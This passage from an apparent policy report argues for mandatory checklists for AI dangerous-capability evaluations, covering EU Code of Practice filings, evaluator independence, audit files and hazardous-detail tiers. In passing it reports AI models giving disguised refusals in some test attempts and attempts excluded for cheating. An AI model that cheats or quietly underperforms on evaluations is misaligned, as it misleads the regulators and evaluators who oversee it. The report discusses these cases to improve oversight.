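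Legislators could make the checklist mandatory by writing its items into law or by giving an agency the power to maintain them. The second option would make updates much easier. A law that required only a summary of test results would not be enough, because a developer could comply by publishing "80% on a hacking benchmark".

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has come closest to a mandatory list. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", such as helping people carry out biological attacks or large-scale cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign it send a "Safety and Security Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time they put a model on the market.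 This report is separate from the public one, and companies may redact the AI Office's version only where national security law requires it.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and that the Commission can request information, gain access to models and recall them from 2 August 2026 onwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign, since regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. However, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing may not protect a company that files a thin report.

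The table compares the wording of the Code with the checklist items from earlier sections.

| Detail | What the EU filing must contain | What the wording doesn't specifically require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | All results relevant to understanding the systemic risks | Tests that the developer considers irrelevant |
| Tasks | A description of the tests and tasks | The number run, and which ones the developer left out |
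| Scoring | How the developer scored the tests | The grader's error rate |
| System | How the developer elicited the model, and how scores compare across versions and settings | The version of the harness and scaffold |
| Attempts and budgets | Nothing separate from elicitation | The number of attempts and the limits on each |
| Excluded runs | Nothing specific | Crashes, refusals and reruns |
| Baseline | A comparison with people, where applicable | Who they were and how long they had |
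| Uncertainty | Nothing specific, although statistical significance is one example of rigour | An interval around each score |
| Raw evidence | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | More samples, unless the AI Office asks for them |

The AI Office could read "how the evaluations were conducted" broadly enough to cover most of the last column. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with any guidance the AI Office issues on the Act. The Office may therefore be able to introduce a checklist through guidance, without new legislation.

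The random samples are a stricter requirement than STREAM's, which lets a developer choose a single example, but five samples can still miss a fault. If a fault affects 30% of attempts, five random samples have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of including at least one affected attempt. AISI found disguised refusals in about 30% of one model's attempts, so five samples would probably have revealed them. If a fault affects only 5% of attempts, the chance falls to 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

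Appendix 3 of the Code sets quality standards for the tests. Signatories must draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and give it tools like those it will have in normal use. Their testers should get enough time (20 business days is appropriate for most tests), enough computing power for reruns, and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that would lower the score. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the signatory searched early and found nobody suitable.

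Without the settings, the AI Office can't judge whether a developer met these standards. "We used state-of-the-art elicitation" could describe an afternoon's work or six months' work. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compares eight developers' public reports with the appendix. One entry notes flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in some tests on weapons of mass destruction. A regulator can check details like these against the logs.

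The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the filing only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office might therefore be able to compare Developer A's score with Developer B's while everyone else still sees only the bare figures of 70% and 80%. The simplest remedy would be to publish the file the AI Office receives, with the hazardous fields withheld.

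The rules on records are stronger. Companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after releasing a model. They must also update the filing for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update must include a version number and explain what changed and why. If Meta had published such an explanation with its July results, readers might know why Muse Spark's score on BioDesign Tools had fallen seven points since April.

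### Who checks the entries

The AI Office could check a filing by running its own tests on the model. Draft rules on the Commission's access to models would cover model weights, the infrastructure that runs them and every level of access the company's own staff have, according to a comment by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which supports the change. With that access, the AI Office could rerun an evaluation with the settings in the developer's filing and see whether it got a similar score.

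Outside evaluators will probably do much of the checking, so their independence matters. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 for the conditions under which outside evaluators work. Evaluators complete a checklist about their relationship with the developer, in which they disclose conflicts of interest and confirm, for example, that the developer had no organisational or financial control over them. A reader could use AEF-1 to judge the evaluator and a list of test settings to judge the score.

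Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. One AEF-1 question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. METR answered no in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman links to METR's disclosures, which suggests that METR told readers about the talks even though the question didn't require it. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

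AEF-1 also has a gap when a developer's competitor owns part of the assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

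None of his examples shows that an evaluator softened a finding. They do show that a checklist question specific enough to rule out vague answers can also exclude the most important case. Replacing "simultaneously" with "in the past four years, or in current negotiations" would close this loophole.

The AI Evaluator Forum had already called for stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies in September 2026. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and argues that no frontier AI company, including a competitor of the one being evaluated, should own or govern the evaluators' organisations. It also argues that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

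EU officials are still working out their own requirements for independent evaluators. Under the Code, an independent evaluator can't depend on the developer financially or operationally, or be under its management. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how to apply the independence and qualification rules, and the AI Office has published a report on the discussion, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

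### From a form to an audit

In medicine, authors could enter a page number beside a CONSORT item they had not covered. A structured file with one field for each checklist item is harder to fill in carelessly, because software can check whether the entries agree. The table shows part of such a file for Developer B's later test, in which its model succeeded in half of the scored attempts.

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
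| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks in the full release | 40 | Harness |
| Attempts planned | 350 | Test plan |
| Attempts started | 340 | Harness |
| Attempts lost to faults | 20 | Harness, confirmed by an engineer |
| Attempts excluded as refusals or cheating | 30 | Reviewer |
| Attempts scored | 290 | Calculated |
| Successes | 145 | Grader |
| Published score | 50% | Calculated |
| Reason for leaving out five tasks | B's computers couldn't run them | Engineer |
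| Scaffold | Withheld as proprietary; shown to an outside evaluator | Engineer |

A program can confirm that 340 attempts minus 20 and 30 leaves 290, and that 145 successes out of 290 is 50%. If B had entered 300 scored attempts by mistake, the program would calculate 48% rather than 50% and return the file before anyone read it.

A named person should sign the file, so that someone is responsible for any false entry. Under the Code, large companies can meet their governance duties partly by assigning a senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, to support and monitor risk management. This manager can't also run research or product development, which makes the risk officer a better signatory than the head of the team that wants to release the model. But the risk officer will rarely know why, say, five tasks didn't run, so the engineer who ran the test should confirm the settings first.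 The Code mentions not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture. A mandatory checklist should come with an explicit ban on retaliation, to protect an engineer who reports that a signed entry is wrong.

Software can't check whether B's 20 faults were real, but an auditor with the logs could read all 50 attempts that B lost or excluded, then a random sample of the 290 it scored. If B had recorded the wrong result for 20 of those 290, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. This works only if the logs are complete, so the harness should number each attempt when it starts, so that deleting one leaves a gap. A developer could still run the test elsewhere without keeping a log, and an auditor might discover this only from computing bills or from staff.

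**Registration.** Before the first scored attempt, the developer would file a dated plan with the regulator, listing the tasks, the number of attempts, the budget and any score that would change its decision. The plan could stay confidential until release. Goldacre's team had to compare medical trials with their registered plans by hand, but software can list every difference in seconds if the plan and the results use the same fields. The developer should still be able to improve a scaffold halfway through, if it records the change and keeps the earlier score.

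A developer can leave a checklist item blank because it doesn't apply, because nobody recorded the detail, or because the detail is hazardous or commercially sensitive. If the developer says an item doesn't apply, the regulator could check that against the rest of the file. If nobody recorded the detail, the regulator could accept the blank once and expect the developer to fix its evaluation harness before the next release. If the developer is withholding the detail, the regulator could require it to show the detail to someone independent.

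### Hazardous and proprietary details

Developers can reasonably object that publishing everything might help an attacker or a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, divides information from biological tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
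| 1 | Everyone | Models tested, an example question with hazardous parts removed, full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Fully specified threats, in-depth methods, details of scaffolds and fine-tuning |
| 3 | The developer and, when appropriate, others responsible for safeguards, such as government agencies | Exploitable weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

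Most checklist items could go in the first tier, because knowing that a developer ran 35 of 40 tasks with ten attempts each doesn't help anyone make a pathogen. Scaffolds are the main difficulty. They can greatly affect a score, but describing them might also help someone misuse the model. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted scaffold details to be public, but there was too little agreement to include them in the first tier. The Forum suggests publishing general principles, such as whether the model used tools, and the hours spent on elicitation. This is a sensible minimum for the public file, and the regulator can receive the full description.

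The Forum also allows the tier to depend on the result. For instance, a developer might not name a model if a test reveals that it has an exploitable weakness. That is reasonable for the weakness itself, but extending the rule to routine settings would be a mistake. Developers would then publish their budgets only when the results were reassuring, and readers would lose these details in the cases that matter most. Some experts cited by the Forum want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders have good reason to want the settings in that case, because weak elicitation can produce the same result.

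For details that must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestation. An independent body, such as a government AI security institute, examines the details, and the developer includes the body's statement in the model report. McCaslin and colleagues let developers use attestation whenever they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest, even for items that the standard doesn't flag as hazardous. This flexibility encourages developers to take part in a voluntary standard, but in a mandatory one it could replace most of the public file with assurances. The regulator should therefore rule out attestation for basic facts such as the number of tasks and attempts.

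Readers also have to trust the attester, since they can't see the evidence it saw. Its statement would be more useful if it listed the documents and logs examined, the time spent, who paid for the work and any disagreement with the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends that companies use several evaluation organisations and allow them to publish their disagreements. If two evaluators have seen the same logs, either can expose a careless approval by the other.

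Payment is harder to fix, because evaluators who rely on a developer's fees have a reason to please that developer, and philanthropic funding is unpredictable. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. Pooling would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but an industry body would still have influence over the money unless someone else chose the evaluators.

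### Cost and release deadlines

The harness can record many of the items without extra work by the developer's staff, including:

- the task file's hash and the list of tasks run
- the model's identifier and settings
- the start time, tokens used and result of each attempt
- the reason each attempt ended, such as an answer, a time limit or a crash

Staff would still have to explain why they excluded tasks, describe the graders and human participants, decide which attempts involved cheating, and estimate how the tested model differs from the released one. These entries take judgement, and some require details that nobody can recover later. Collecting them during the test takes much less work than collecting them in the week before release.

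The Code reduces the reporting burden in several ways. Small companies can give less detail, and developers can refer to earlier filings instead of repeating them. A company acting in good faith can file up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. The interim version has to justify the release and cover any material changes to the wider risks, but it doesn't have to include the test documentation. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees how the developer tested it. Since the harness has already recorded the basic settings, the AI Office could reasonably require them on the day of release and allow extra time only for the written explanations.

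### Box-ticking

Companies could learn to satisfy a checklist without improving their tests. STREAM's concrete wording makes it harder to give empty answers, and an audit makes it riskier to give false ones, but neither stops a developer from accurately describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in STREAM.

A legal requirement makes this problem worse if officials treat a complete file as evidence of safety. Companies that follow the Code are already presumed to comply with the law. The regulator should therefore decide separately whether the file is complete, which is mostly clerical, and whether the tests support the developer's conclusion, which takes expertise. The second decision will often be uncertain even when the developer discloses every setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that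 results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test.

### Fixing the methods too early

A mandatory list could also lock in today's methods. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that testing systems and groups of agents introduces many more sources of variation than testing a single model. A list written for single models would have no field for the number of agents or how they communicate. Participants at an event described by UK AISI thought report templates could be useful, but left open how flexible the templates should be, given the range of evaluations testers may need.

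The checklist would specify what developers must disclose but let them choose their own tests. It would have a short, stable core and separate modules for agents, human graders or groups of models, which could change more often. Each version would be dated, and developers would state in every file which version they followed. A developer that had already registered its test plan when a new version came out could finish under the old one.

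If one body maintained the checklist for several countries, developers wouldn't have to reformat their answers for slightly different national lists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a plausible candidate. Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and it has already written guidance for evaluators. The network couldn't penalise anyone, so each government would have to adopt the checklist in its own rules.

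### Tests that never appear

Even a fully completed checklist for each published result won't reveal a test that the developer left out. Suppose a model would solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, and its developer runs five tests of 40 such tasks each. By chance alone, the lowest of the five scores will be about 41% on average. The developer could publish only that score, with every field complete and a correctly calculated confidence interval, and readers would underestimate the model's ability.

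The checklist needs an inventory of every dangerous-capability evaluation the developer started, including abandoned ones. Each line would give the test's name, date and model variant, and say whether the result is public, confidential or missing, with a reason. Companies that follow the European Commission's Code must already give the AI Office all results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", but they first judge which results are relevant. An inventory would let the AI Office question that judgement, and a public version would show everyone else how many results had not been published.

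It is difficult to decide what counts as a test, because engineers may run a benchmark hundreds of times while they train a model, often on a few tasks only to check that the software works. Listing every run would make the important ones hard to find. A workable rule might count any run that the developer registered, any that it completed on a version close to the released model, and any whose result reached the people who decided on the release. A developer could still run a test informally and register it only if it liked the result, which is another reason to give an auditor the logs.

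Outside evaluators can fill some of the remaining gaps by publishing their own results. Under the Code, companies give a number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.
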